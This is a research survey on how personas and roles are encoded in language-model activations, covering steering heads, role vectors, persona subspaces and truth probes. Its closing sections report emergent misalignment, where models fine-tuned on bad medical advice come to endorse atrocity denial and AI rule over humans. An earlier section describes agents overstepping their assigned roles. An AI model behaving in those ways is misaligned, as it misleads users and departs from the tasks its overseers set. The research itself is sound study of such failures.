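They first computed the trait vector before and after every attention and MLP layer. Its direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant to the end. They then divided that layer's trait vector among its heads. Because an attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, its difference in means is also a sum:

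f = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_H

where fᵢ is the difference in means of what head i writes and H is the number of heads. They scored each head by the dot product fᵢ·f. These scores add up to f·f, the squared length of the whole vector, so each one measures how much of the layer's trait vector comes from that head. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

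To test whether the model uses these heads, they set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero while using a system prompt to elicit the trait. They did this first in layer 20, then in two other layers where steering had been effective. Trait scores dropped sharply, while removing random heads caused no such drop. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable throughout, and instruction following did not get worse when they removed the heads in layer 20. These results support both modulation and preservation, though MMLU is not a very sensitive test.

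Steering only the three heads also gave a better trade-off between trait and coherence. Izawa and colleagues computed the average trait score that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 17.8 for the usual method of steering the stream after the MLP layer, 29.6 for steering it just after the attention layer, and 60.7 for steering the heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

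Steering the heads is still a form of steering the residual stream, because a vector added to a head's output reaches the stream as a fixed vector. But this vector contains only what the three heads contribute. It works better than the ordinary trait vector, which suggests that the ordinary vector combines the trait with other differences between the two sets of replies, and that these differences cause part of the damage. Some of the overlap between persona and task in other experiments may therefore come from how researchers estimate the direction, not from how the model stores the persona.

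All three exceptions in Llama came from amplifying harmful traits (malice, flattery or hallucination), where steering the stream after the attention layer worked best. For these traits, steering the stream also sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies involve more than style and rely partly on the same circuits as factual reasoning. In two larger models, they found style modulation heads spread over several attention layers, so traits may not generally be this easy to locate.

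### Vectors for 29 professions

A profession, unlike a trait such as humour, might affect whether an answer is correct. In *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 roles, mostly professions such as chemist, nurse and lawyer, and tested whether they made models better at the matching subject.

For each role, another model wrote 128 short requests that a person in that role might make. Potertì and colleagues calculated the role's vector by subtracting the average activation for 128 general requests from the average for the role's requests. Neither set included instructions to play a role. Much of the chemist vector may therefore represent the subject of chemistry.

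The procedure gives one candidate vector for each layer at each of several token positions. Potertì and colleagues tested every candidate on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They kept the one that raised the score in the matching subject most when added, excluding any that also raised the score when projected out of every layer. They used 70% of the questions for selection and 30% for the final test. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 9B as percentage changes from the original score, so a rise of 9.5% in maths means going from 29% correct to about 32%.

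| Vector | Matching subject | Added: matching subject | Added: maths | Removed: matching subject | Removed: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Maths | +9.5% | +9.5% | −25.0% | −25.0% |
| Nurse | Medicine | +2.4% | +16.7% | −4.7% | −5.9% |
| Biologist | Natural science | +11.2% | +10.7% | −2.6% | −3.6% |
| Lawyer | Law | +1.4% | −3.6% | −3.6% | −7.1% |
| Politician | Politics | +0.5% | +4.7% | −1.6% | +46.4% |
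| Psychologist | Psychology | +3.1% | +4.7% | −5.0% | +34.5% |

Most vectors raised scores at least a little in their own subject, but they often raised them as much or more in other subjects. The nurse vector improved the maths score more than the mathematician vector did. In medicine, the physicist and electrical engineer vectors each raised the score by 5.9%, more than any of the five medical vectors. The effects of removing a vector were no more specific to its subject. Removing the mathematician vector lowered the scores in all eight subjects, and removing the politician vector raised the maths score from 29% to more than 42%. These results show that the vectors don't mainly contain the expertise of the professions they are named after.

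The scores also appear to include questions used to select the vectors. The reserved law test has 60 questions, but the model's original score of 69% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 60. It does match 138 out of the full 200. Some of the reported changes in law are only 0.7%, which is one answer in 138. If the scores cover all the questions, the gains partly result from choosing the best of many candidates.

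A test on MedQA, a separate set of medical exam questions, avoids this problem. Gemma 2 9B answered 52% of them correctly without steering and between 53.6% and 55.0% when steered with each of the five medical vectors. But Potertì and colleagues did not try the physicist vector or a random one on the same questions, so the improvement could be real and have nothing to do with medicine.

An earlier version of the work, *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025), used the same questions throughout to select and test the vectors. It reports detailed results for Qwen-7B, where removing vectors had even more erratic effects. Removing the statistician vector lowered the psychology score by 69.7%, from 66% to about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer in the expected way, not just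 some knowledge of psychology. Removing the mathematician vector, which should be similar, changed no score by more than 4.2%.

### Knowledge, or the use of knowledge

If adding a role vector raises accuracy, the vector might supply knowledge or change how the model uses the knowledge it already has. The same vector is added for every question, which limits what it can supply. For example, if a mathematician vector helps with both 5 × 16 and 7 × 12, it can't be supplying the answer, which is 80 for the first and 84 for the second.

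A fixed vector could still help in other ways. It could help across a whole subject, for example by making the chemical sense of an ambiguous word more likely. It could activate computations the model already has, as the gateway hypothesis proposes. Or it could correct a tendency to choose one answer letter too often, which would raise the score without drawing on knowledge of the subject. The large gains in maths after removing the politician and psychologist vectors look more like the result of correcting such a tendency than of making more mathematical knowledge available, though the published scores aren't enough to tell.

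Different experiments could tell these explanations apart. Shuffling the answer options would show whether the effect depends on the letters. One could also invent a chemical compound, describe it in the prompt and ask questions about it. The model can't have learned about the compound in training, so a chemist vector that improved these answers would have to be changing how the model uses the prompt. A third experiment could take the questions that the model gets right only with the vector and train a probe to read the correct answer from the activations without it. If the probe succeeds, the information was already in the activations and the vector helped the model use it.

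Potertì and colleagues tested what their vectors represent by adding each one at three times its normal strength while asking the model what a meaningless symbol stood for. A judge model then decided whether the explanation was related to the profession. With the chemist vector, Llama-3.1-8B described the symbol as a chemical radical. In Gemma 2 9B, however, only 30% of the directions that raised the score in the matching subject passed this test, and in the smallest Qwen model 6% did. They acknowledge that the directions may represent something other than roles. They also compare their results with prompting, citing earlier research which found that telling a model it is, say, a physicist has no effect on accuracy or a slightly negative one. If playing a physicist doesn't help but the physicist vector does, the benefit probably comes from something in the vector other than the role.

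### Keeping agents to their jobs

An agent in a team can fail by doing another agent's job. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this role overstepping in *Mind Your Own Role*, such as when a code reviewer who is supposed to comment on a program rewrites it. They studied two software development systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B playing every role.

For each job, they ran the same subtasks with and without the job's instruction and took the average difference in the activation of the last token. This gives the steering vector v. They also trained a linear probe to distinguish work that stayed within the job from work that overstepped it. At every token the model writes, the probe estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping, and the vector enters in proportion:

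h′ = h + αpv

With α = 1, an agent that the probe considers 90% likely to be overstepping receives 0.9v, and one at 10% receives 0.1v.

On 1,200 software tasks, the share with at least one case of overstepping fell from 42.7% to 7.8% for ChatDev with Qwen, and from 25.3% to 7.8% for MetaGPT with Llama. The finished programs also improved. The quality score in the table averages how complete the program is, whether it runs, and how well it matches the request.

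| System and model | Quality, before → after | Time per task, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen | 0.755 → 0.838 | 341 s → 211 s | 37,700 → 24,300 |
| ChatDev, Llama | 0.745 → 0.820 | 365 s → 244 s | 39,200 → 26,500 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 0.666 → 0.734 | 469 s → 313 s | 43,600 → 31,900 |
| MetaGPT, Llama | 0.685 → 0.761 | 499 s → 319 s | 47,800 → 29,300 |

These are clear gains on realistic tasks. They are more convincing than the scores for professional role vectors because Yang and colleagues built the vectors and probes from a different set of software problems. Fine-tuning the model for each job worked almost as well but took almost nine times as much computation to prepare.

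Adjusting the vector's strength dynamically matters because the vector has side effects. When Yang and colleagues added it at full strength all the time, overstepping in ChatDev with Qwen fell further, to 5.9% of tasks, but quality was 0.821 instead of 0.838, and agents that were already doing their own job sometimes produced meaningless text. Capping, like dynamic strength, intervenes less when the model is already where the researcher wants it. Good task scores under either method show that a well-timed intervention does little harm overall, but they don't show that the role direction contains no task information.

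In Qwen, steering corrected overstepping best at layers 16 to 20 of 28. It had little effect near the final layer, although the probe could still detect overstepping there. Like the layer evidence for the gateway hypothesis, this is consistent with a gate but does not establish one.

The quality score measures the whole team, so better programs don't show that steering preserved each agent's task information. A more direct test would compare an agent's conclusions about the task with and without steering. Yang and colleagues give one example that allows this comparison. The reviewer looked at a program that should have presented cultural facts but didn't. Without steering, it identified the missing function and began to write new code. With steering, it identified the same missing function and told the programmer to add it. Only the reviewer's response to the problem changed, as expected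 if role directions are separate from task information. Comparing many reviews in this way would show whether the example is typical.

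## Removing or rescaling a persona subspace

Capping and probability-weighted steering both adjust the size of the intervention to the model's state, but each works along a single direction. Malik and ElSherief's method, PaSS (Persona as a Subspace), rescales an activation's component in a subspace of 18 to 36 directions, so the change is proportional to the size of that component. They call the task modulation because the prompt has already given the model a persona, which PaSS strengthens or weakens.

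### How PaSS finds and rescales a persona

Extraction starts with 350 competition problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500. The model reads each problem after "You are an assistant." and again after a persona version such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji." Malik and ElSherief average the activations over each prompt and run INLP on the averages. If P₁ to P_K are the projections from the K rounds, they split any activation into

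h_content = P_K … P₁h
h_persona = h − h_content

At layer 20, the layer used in most tests, the persona part had 18 to 23 dimensions in Llama-3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B. By the k/d rule, 22 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would contain about 0.5% of a random vector's squared length. PaSS therefore removes a much smaller share of the space than INLP removed from BERT in the part-of-speech experiment.

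When the model reads a new prompt, PaSS replaces each token's activation with h′ = h_content + β·h_persona. Suppose again that h = (3, 5) and that the persona occupies only the first coordinate:

| β | New activation | Effect on the persona part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (6, 5) | Doubled |
| 1 | (3, 5) | Unchanged |
| 0 | (0, 5) | Removed |
| −1 | (−3, 5) | Reversed |

Reversing the persona component (β = −1) moves the activation twice as far as removing it (β = 0), possibly to a point that no ordinary prompt would produce. Removal and reversal can also have opposite effects. Nadaf prevented misalignment by projecting out a persona subspace during fine-tuning. But Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating after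 subtraction pushes the persona reading below zero.

Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary reference point. If activations averaged (2, 5) on plain prompts and (3, 5) on emoji prompts, the emoji instruction would have added 1 to the first coordinate, but β = 0 would subtract 3. Matching the plain prompts would require β = 2/3. LEACE avoids this problem by measuring from the overall average. PaSS measures from the origin, so it also rescales whatever the two kinds of prompt share.

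### Scaling and adding

Let r be the strength of a persona in an activation. Adding a fixed vector changes it to r + α, and scaling changes it to βr. Suppose r = 1 for a prompt that lightly encourages emoji and r = 10 for one that requires them. Adding 2 gives 3 and 12, which triples the first value but raises the second by only a fifth. Setting β to 2 doubles both. Removing the persona by addition requires subtracting 1 for the first prompt and 10 for the second, while setting β to 0 removes it from both.

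Scaling also preserves the proportions between directions within the subspace. If an activation has readings of 4 and 1 along two persona directions, doubling gives 8 and 2. A fixed vector adds the same amounts to every prompt's activations, whatever their existing readings. This difference could matter in practice, because *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which used directions for the Big Five personality traits, found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode added steering vectors.

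Scaling the persona component h_persona by a factor β has two drawbacks. It cannot introduce a persona that is absent, because any multiple of zero is zero. It also changes the activation's dot product with a task direction t by (β − 1)(t·h_persona), so if h_persona overlaps with t, the damage is greatest when the persona is strongest.

### Effects on six personas

Malik and ElSherief tested the method on another 150 MATH-500 problems with three random seeds. They counted emoji and capital letters, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the other personas from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage change in each persona's score at two settings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

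| Persona | Llama, −1 | Llama, +1 | Qwen, −1 | Qwen, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −54.0* | +71.4* | −76.7* | +116.7 |
| Capitals | −15.4* | +15.3* | −71.2* | +94.5* |
| Indian culture | −79.1* | +93.0* | not reported | not reported |
| Chinese | −44.4* | +6.6 | −8.4* | −0.4 |
| Frustrated | −12.3* | +6.3 | −52.6* | −9.9 |
| Refusal | −4.3 | +1.1 | −1.5 | +6.8 |

The method had large effects on emoji in both models and on Indian culture in Llama, but no significant effect on refusal. It lowered frustration in both models but did not significantly raise it in either. The judge model also agreed least with people on frustration. Its ratings correlated at 0.65 and 0.70 with those of two human judges, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the Chinese persona.

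Simpler methods sometimes beat PaSS. Adding the difference in means had a much smaller effect than PaSS on emoji in Llama (−16.7% and +30%), but it reduced capitals (by 21.5%) and Chinese (by 51.3%) more than PaSS did. Another baseline, which used a principal component of the differences, raised Chinese by 63.6% at −1 and lowered it by 34.5% at +1, so the vector seems to work but with its sign reversed. With the sign corrected, it would have amplified Chinese far more than PaSS did.

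The meaning of the +1 column is also somewhat ambiguous. According to the formula, β = 1 leaves the model unchanged, but when Malik and ElSherief compare two wordings of the emoji prompt, they label 0 as the baseline and 1 as an increase. For the wording "uses emoji", the persona score is 0.185 at −1, 0.395 at 0 and 0.539 at 1. The drop from 0.395 to 0.185 is 53%, close to the table's 54.0%, so the table probably uses 0 as its baseline too.

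If the experiment followed the formula, the +1 column compares the unedited model with one whose persona part is missing, so its gains would show the effect of the prompt. The coefficient might instead be the multiple of h_persona that the method adds to the original activation. In that case, 0 changes nothing, −1 removes the persona part and +1 doubles it. The persona part affects behaviour on both readings, which supports modulation, but only the second makes the +1 results evidence that PaSS can strengthen a persona beyond what the prompt produces.

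### New tasks and new wording

If the subspace represents a persona and not a feature of maths prompts, it should work on other tasks. Malik and ElSherief took subspaces from MATH-500 and applied them to general instructions (TinyAlpaca), school maths (GSM8K) and harmful requests (AdvBench). The table shows each method's range of control on the new task as a percentage of its range on MATH-500, followed by the change in a content score that runs from 0 to 1.

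| Persona and new task | PaSS | Difference in means | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, general instructions | 23%, −0.006 | 138%, −0.034 | 71%, −0.042 |
| Chinese, school maths | 85%, −0.014 | 200%, −0.128 | 98%, −0.112 |
| Refusal, harmful requests | 263%, −0.038 | 59%, −0.167 | 71%, −0.146 |

PaSS changed the content score least in every row. The emoji result is weak evidence that it preserves content, because the method had lost 77% of its range there, and an edit that barely affects the persona should do little damage. The Chinese result is better evidence, since PaSS kept most of its range and the content score hardly fell. The refusal result provides little evidence about preservation. The content score rates how fully an answer meets the request, which a refusal by definition does not do, so in this case the score does not measure content independently of the persona.

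Malik and ElSherief also ran a test on IFEval, where a prompt may contain several explicit instructions. They extracted a subspace for "does not use commas" from maths prompts and applied it to 66 IFEval tasks that forbid commas. Compliance with that rule fell by 44% at a scale of −2 and rose by 10% when they amplified the subspace. Compliance with the other instructions varied by up to 8%, and the content score by up to 20%. This is reasonable evidence that the subspace affects the comma rule much more than the other instructions, though the variation in content is not negligible.

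The IFEval prompts phrase the rule in many ways, such as "refrain from using commas" and "there should be no commas", so the subspace isn't tied to one sentence. But the subspace might still respond to the word "commas", since all these versions mention it. PaSS edits the activations of the prompt, including those of the instruction itself. Turning down a persona could therefore work by making the instruction harder for later layers to extract, without changing any separate representation of the character the model is playing.

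### Persona left in the content part

To test whether the two parts are independent, Malik and ElSherief trained new probes to identify the persona from the content part alone. They used a linear probe and two non-linear ones: a kernel classifier, which compares activations by distance, and a small neural network. These are the accuracies for Llama at layer 20, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Persona | Linear | Kernel | Neural network | Share of mean difference left |
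|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.499 | 0.726 | 0.644 | 0.156 |
| Capitals | 0.489 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.158 |
| Frustrated | 0.507 | 0.763 | 0.630 | 0.134 |
| Emoji | 0.553 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.253 |
| Chinese | 0.490 | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.115 |
| Indian culture | 0.516 | 0.727 | 0.689 | 0.162 |

The linear probes perform near chance, as INLP is designed to ensure, but the non-linear ones identify the persona 63% to 79% of the time. The content part therefore still contains persona information, which later layers might use. Malik and ElSherief acknowledge that the separation is not exact.

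The last column shows that even the linear separation is slightly incomplete, since 12% to 25% of the length of the difference in means stays in the content part. Linear probes can use this remainder to do only slightly better than chance. Along the remaining direction, a random prompt with the persona ranks above a random prompt without it 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

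These probes covered one model, one layer and one kind of prompt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of a related idea, removing language subspaces. They estimated the subspaces from maths problems translated into 11 languages, then removed them from activations for a different set of problems. In three of four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% at selected layers. But a probe trained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, at every layer and removal strength tested.

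One likely reason is that the subspace equalised the languages' averages only for the problems used to estimate it. The result shows that success on one data set may not carry over to another, and the PaSS transfer tests measured only replies, without repeating the probes. However, Punglia and colleagues did not use INLP, so PaSS might not fail in the same way.

A direction can also reappear after an edit meant to remove it. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model so that the matrices writing to the residual stream could not write along its persona subspace. When the persona was extracted again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside that subspace. Adding the subspace back also triggered misalignment at the same strength as before.

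### Content in the persona part

The independence probes test for persona information in the content part. Testing for task information in the persona part matters more for preservation, because PaSS removes or rescales that part and changes any task information it contains.

The emoji subspace gives some reason to worry that removing a persona subspace also removes content. Malik and ElSherief used its 22 directions cumulatively, starting with the first one INLP found. Replies contained 9.5 emoji on average with one direction and 13.5 with all 22, so the first direction accounts for most of the effect. They report that, after the emoji pattern had settled, further directions helped erase concepts associated with the content. If so, running INLP until its probe fails removes more than the persona. Elsewhere, though, they interpret the falling accuracy of their content probes as a sign that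 persona and content are becoming independent.

The maths scores are too weak to show whether this matters. Malik and ElSherief limited replies to 150 tokens, which is short for a competition problem, so many replies probably stopped before reaching an answer. The content scores are only about 0.20 to 0.30. A test that cuts most long solutions short would not detect damage to the model's ability to finish them.

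For emoji, the content score ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 across the five settings. Malik and ElSherief call this consistent, but the lowest score is about a quarter below the highest. With 150 problems and a score near 0.26, one standard error for a single run is up to 0.036, so the difference could be noise or a real loss.

Some of their personas also change the task. Replying in Chinese, for example, can affect whether the maths is right. Punglia and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-7B by weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it in later ones:

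| Edit | Correct | In the requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The larger edit improved the maths partly by moving replies into other languages. Putting the worked examples in Chinese, without editing the activations, had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and lowering the share of replies in the problem's own language by 95 points. Language therefore affects the calculation, so an unchanged maths score after an edit to the Chinese persona could reflect a gain and a loss that cancel out.

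The persona was even more closely tied to the task in another PaSS experiment. Malik and ElSherief extracted a subspace for an assistant that does not stereotype and tested it on 800 questions about people from different social groups. When a question gives too little information to choose between two people, the correct answer is "unknown". Raising the coefficient made Llama choose "unknown" more often. This control is useful, but it works by changing the answer, which should stay the same if role and task are separate.

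### Speakers and sounds in speech models

Researchers had already tested both halves of the separation in speech models. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied models trained to predict upcoming audio. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds), then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in each set of averages.

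In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average cosine of 0.13 with their closest phone directions. This is nearly orthogonal, though chance would give about 0.1 for the closest of so many directions in 512 dimensions. Projecting out all 40 speaker directions gives stronger evidence of separation. It raised a linear classifier's error in identifying the speaker from 0.45% to 82.3% but barely changed the error in identifying the phone, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Two other models gave similar results.

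Removing the speaker subspace worked less well when Liu and colleagues built it from speakers other than those they tested, and the speaker error rose to only 65.5%. Results on a phone test, which compared short sequences of speech sounds, also improved in this case, so the projection did not harm the phonetic content.

Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* that speaker and phone directions were highly orthogonal in six trained models. They removed the main speaker directions one at a time and measured how much of the variation among phones remained. More remained in layers where a classifier could identify phones more accurately. An untrained copy of the 2023 model had strongly aligned speaker and phone directions, so training appears to have created at least part of the separation.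 But the evidence on training is mixed, because an untrained copy of another model also had fairly high orthogonality in its final layers.

Speech is a favourable case for separation because almost anyone can pronounce any sound. Liu and colleagues expected separation because of this independence between speaker and phone. A persona is less independent of content, since a nurse and a lawyer talk about different things and may need to give different advice. The speech results show that a network can learn to keep information about the speaker separate from content, but they don't show that language models do this for personas.

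### The claim that personality is orthogonal to reasoning

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind for language models, that personality and reasoning occupy separate subspaces. The experiments use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Wang trained it to estimate a fictional character's Big Five traits from three randomly chosen sentences, using scores that another language model had assigned after reading the character's full profile. The abstract describes the base model as frozen, but the method fine-tunes its last four layers.

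On new samples, the average squared error was 0.0113, which Wang treats as about 99% accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, this is a typical error of about 0.11, and Wang does not compare it with the error from always guessing the average score. The result suggests that a fine-tuned model can estimate personality from text, but it is not evidence of where reasoning is located in the model.

The evidence for orthogonality is a two-dimensional t-SNE map, made by Wang, in which characters with similar openness scores lie close together. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve angles, so the map cannot show that two subspaces are orthogonal. The map also contains no reasoning task. The training does penalise overlap between directions, but only between those for different personality traits.

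Wang also steered the model towards a villain persona and found that steering at layers 14 to 16 gave the best balance between villainy and coherent text. The paper claims negligible loss on general intelligence benchmarks but reports no benchmark scores. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence and multiple-choice scores can diverge, so coherence is a poor substitute for those scores. The claim that personality is orthogonal to reasoning is therefore essentially untested here.

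Other evidence suggests that personality and ability overlap in some areas. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steered the Big Five traits using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and then tested social intelligence. Increasing agreeableness improved anger management but slightly impaired tasks that require acting for oneself. Increasing openness improved creativity and adaptability but worsened the handling of responsibilities. Arithmetic might still be unaffected, but the abilities that changed are part of the task for a model that gives social advice.

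### Moving role and value separately

PaSS changes the persona and checks whether the answer stays the same. A more informative design would also find directions for the task information and change it and the persona independently. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (Song, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this for two language models that accept speech, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio, but "role" there means which recording a question asks about, not a persona or a message role.

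In one example, MOSS-Audio was given a recording saying that a woman's backpack was orange, then one saying that her suitcase was purple. Asked about the suitcase, it answered orange, although it answered correctly when given the suitcase recording alone or when asked about the backpack. The model could extract both colours but selected the wrong one for the suitcase question.

To calculate the role subspace, Song and colleagues kept the recordings the same and changed which object the question asked about. For the value subspace, they kept the question the same and changed the irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the backpack. Each subspace had four dimensions. They removed any overlap with the role subspace before calculating the value subspace, so the two are orthogonal by construction. They point out that orthogonality does not make the later computations independent.

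They then added role and value differences from other examples, one layer at a time, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two competing answers. Role differences had the largest effect at layer 23 of 36 in MOSS (2.14) and layer 22 in MiMo (1.15). Value differences mattered more in the middle of the network. At layer 16, changing the value shifted the gap by 1.51 in MOSS and 0.95 in MiMo, even after the role had changed.

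Role influenced which fact the models used but did not fully control it. Changing the irrelevant value still had a noticeable effect, which a strict gate would have prevented. The effects of role and value were also not additive, since their combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by an amount that varied across layers and models.

Song and colleagues also tested edits at layer 20 on mistakes that the models had made by themselves. One edit strengthened the role of the correct recording, and another moved the value subspace halfway towards a different irrelevant fact. These are the shares of errors that each corrected:

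| Edit | MOSS-Audio | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 43.0% | 62.2% |
| Value | 68.4% | 67.6% |
| Both | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Almost all previously correct answers stayed correct. The edits required knowing which recording was relevant, so they can help investigate the errors but cannot yet prevent them.

The same design could be applied to personas to test whether frustration acts as a push or a gate. One activation difference would come from plain and frustrated prompts, and another from 5 × 16 and 5 × 17. PaSS doesn't run this test because it finds no separate directions for the task information.

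A test of whether an edit preserves information also has to include questions that depend on what the edit might have removed. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in MOSS with that layer's output from a run that contained only the relevant recording. This corrected many answers about that recording, but the model then got almost every question about the earlier recording wrong.

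## Whether the model's beliefs change with its role

When the task information is factual, researchers can test whether it stays the same when the role changes by examining the model's activations, which is more direct than scoring its answers. Physicists in Charles Darwin's day believed that an invisible aether carried light waves, and a model playing Darwin in 1882 may agree. If role and task information are separate, the model's activations should still represent this claim as false.

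### Reading truth from activations

A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained one on the last-token activations of 800 true and 800 false factual statements. The probe's score, s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, should be high for "Paris is the capital city of France" and low for "Paris is the capital city of Germany."

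Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so they also rescaled them:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here F is the average score of known false statements and T is the average score of known true ones, so a typical falsehood gets a z of 0 and a typical truth gets a z of 1. For example, if F is −2 and T is 3, a raw score of −1 becomes a z of 0.2. They call a rise in z a lift. Because fine-tuning can change the direction in which a model encodes truth, they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They kept the original probe for personas set by a prompt.

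The probe was trained on plain text, but giving the model a persona requires a chat template. When statements were placed inside a template in Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked true ones above false ones 92% of the time at layer 56, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Some of the published results come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight.

### Darwin in 1882

The experiment used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would probably have believed, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If the first group's truth scores rise relative to the second's, the persona's beliefs have affected the scores.

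Sturgeon and colleagues created the personas in four ways. The first three were a system prompt, a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person, and fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies. The fourth, Open Character Training, first trains the model to follow a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

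Llama identified itself as the character in every reply under the system prompt, in 98.4% of replies after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 50.4% after 32 biographical examples, but the truth scores changed little. On Qwen3-8B, the original probe's scores were rescaled so that false and true are 1 apart. Scores for claims the character would have believed rose by only 0.03 relative to the other claims under a prompt or examples. They rose by 0.09 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.05 after Open Character Training.

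The false beliefs made these small gains because their scores fell less than those of other statements, not because they started to look true. At layer 30 of Llama, the system prompt lowered the average raw score of every kind of statement. Simple truths fell by 2.38, falsehoods that the character would have rejected by 1.88, and falsehoods that the character would have believed by 0.91.

In Llama, some of this relative gain also depends little on the particular character. Putting biographical facts from the other personas in the prompt produced a gain about three quarters as large as the matching biography did (0.67 against 0.88 in raw units). In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a gain.

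Sturgeon and colleagues tested how committed the models were to the character's false beliefs by writing one into the model's reply and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended 14.2% of these beliefs, compared with 64.9% of true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. The statements it defended tended to have higher truth scores, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

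This is good evidence that a model keeps its beliefs when it plays a role. A model can speak as Darwin throughout a conversation while its activations, and its response to a challenge, still indicate that it considers the aether a mistake. However, the challenge test does not measure how often the character would have made the false claim, because the researchers supplied it themselves.

### When training changes more than the character

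Sturgeon and colleagues compared these personas with emergent misalignment, mainly using models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows how often the model's answers to follow-up questions were consistent with the false claim.

| Training | Lift of false claims | Defended when challenged | Consistent with the claim later |
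|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The false claims for the two kinds of character training are the character's beliefs. The lift for emergent misalignment covers denial of historical atrocities and praise for the leaders responsible, while the behavioural rates cover 13 categories of false claim. The lift for Open Character Training is a gain relative to claims the character would have rejected, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two lifts.

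The size of the effect is also uncertain. At layer 56, Open Character Training produced a gain of 0.20 with a retrained probe and 0.04 with the original one. Keeping the original direction but recalibrating the scale gave 0.39. All three gains are positive, and the trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This deeper character training therefore seems to change more than the model's manner, but the probe results don't establish how much more.

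Emergent misalignment raised some truth scores far from medicine. These are the lifts for false claims in seven of the 13 categories:

| False claims | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for leaders responsible for atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Endorsement of violence | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
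| AI rule over humans | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Kindness is foolish (control) | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Simple facts (control) | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The shift extends to subjects absent from the training data, but unevenly. Only the two categories about atrocities rose clearly in all three models, and one of them consists largely of moral judgements, such as calling Hitler a visionary leader. Holocaust denial is a plain factual error, so the first row is more important.

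The amount of training does not explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on about 7,000 replies in the character of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings as the misaligned model. The lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for emergent misalignment in the same comparison. The new probe does not explain the difference either. In Llama, the lift for atrocity denial was 0.48 with the original probe and scale, higher than the 0.29 with the retrained probe.

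The behavioural results are harder to interpret because the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including claims about simple facts such as the capital of France. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge test measures a general reluctance to back down, so the evidence for a changed worldview comes mainly from the probe.

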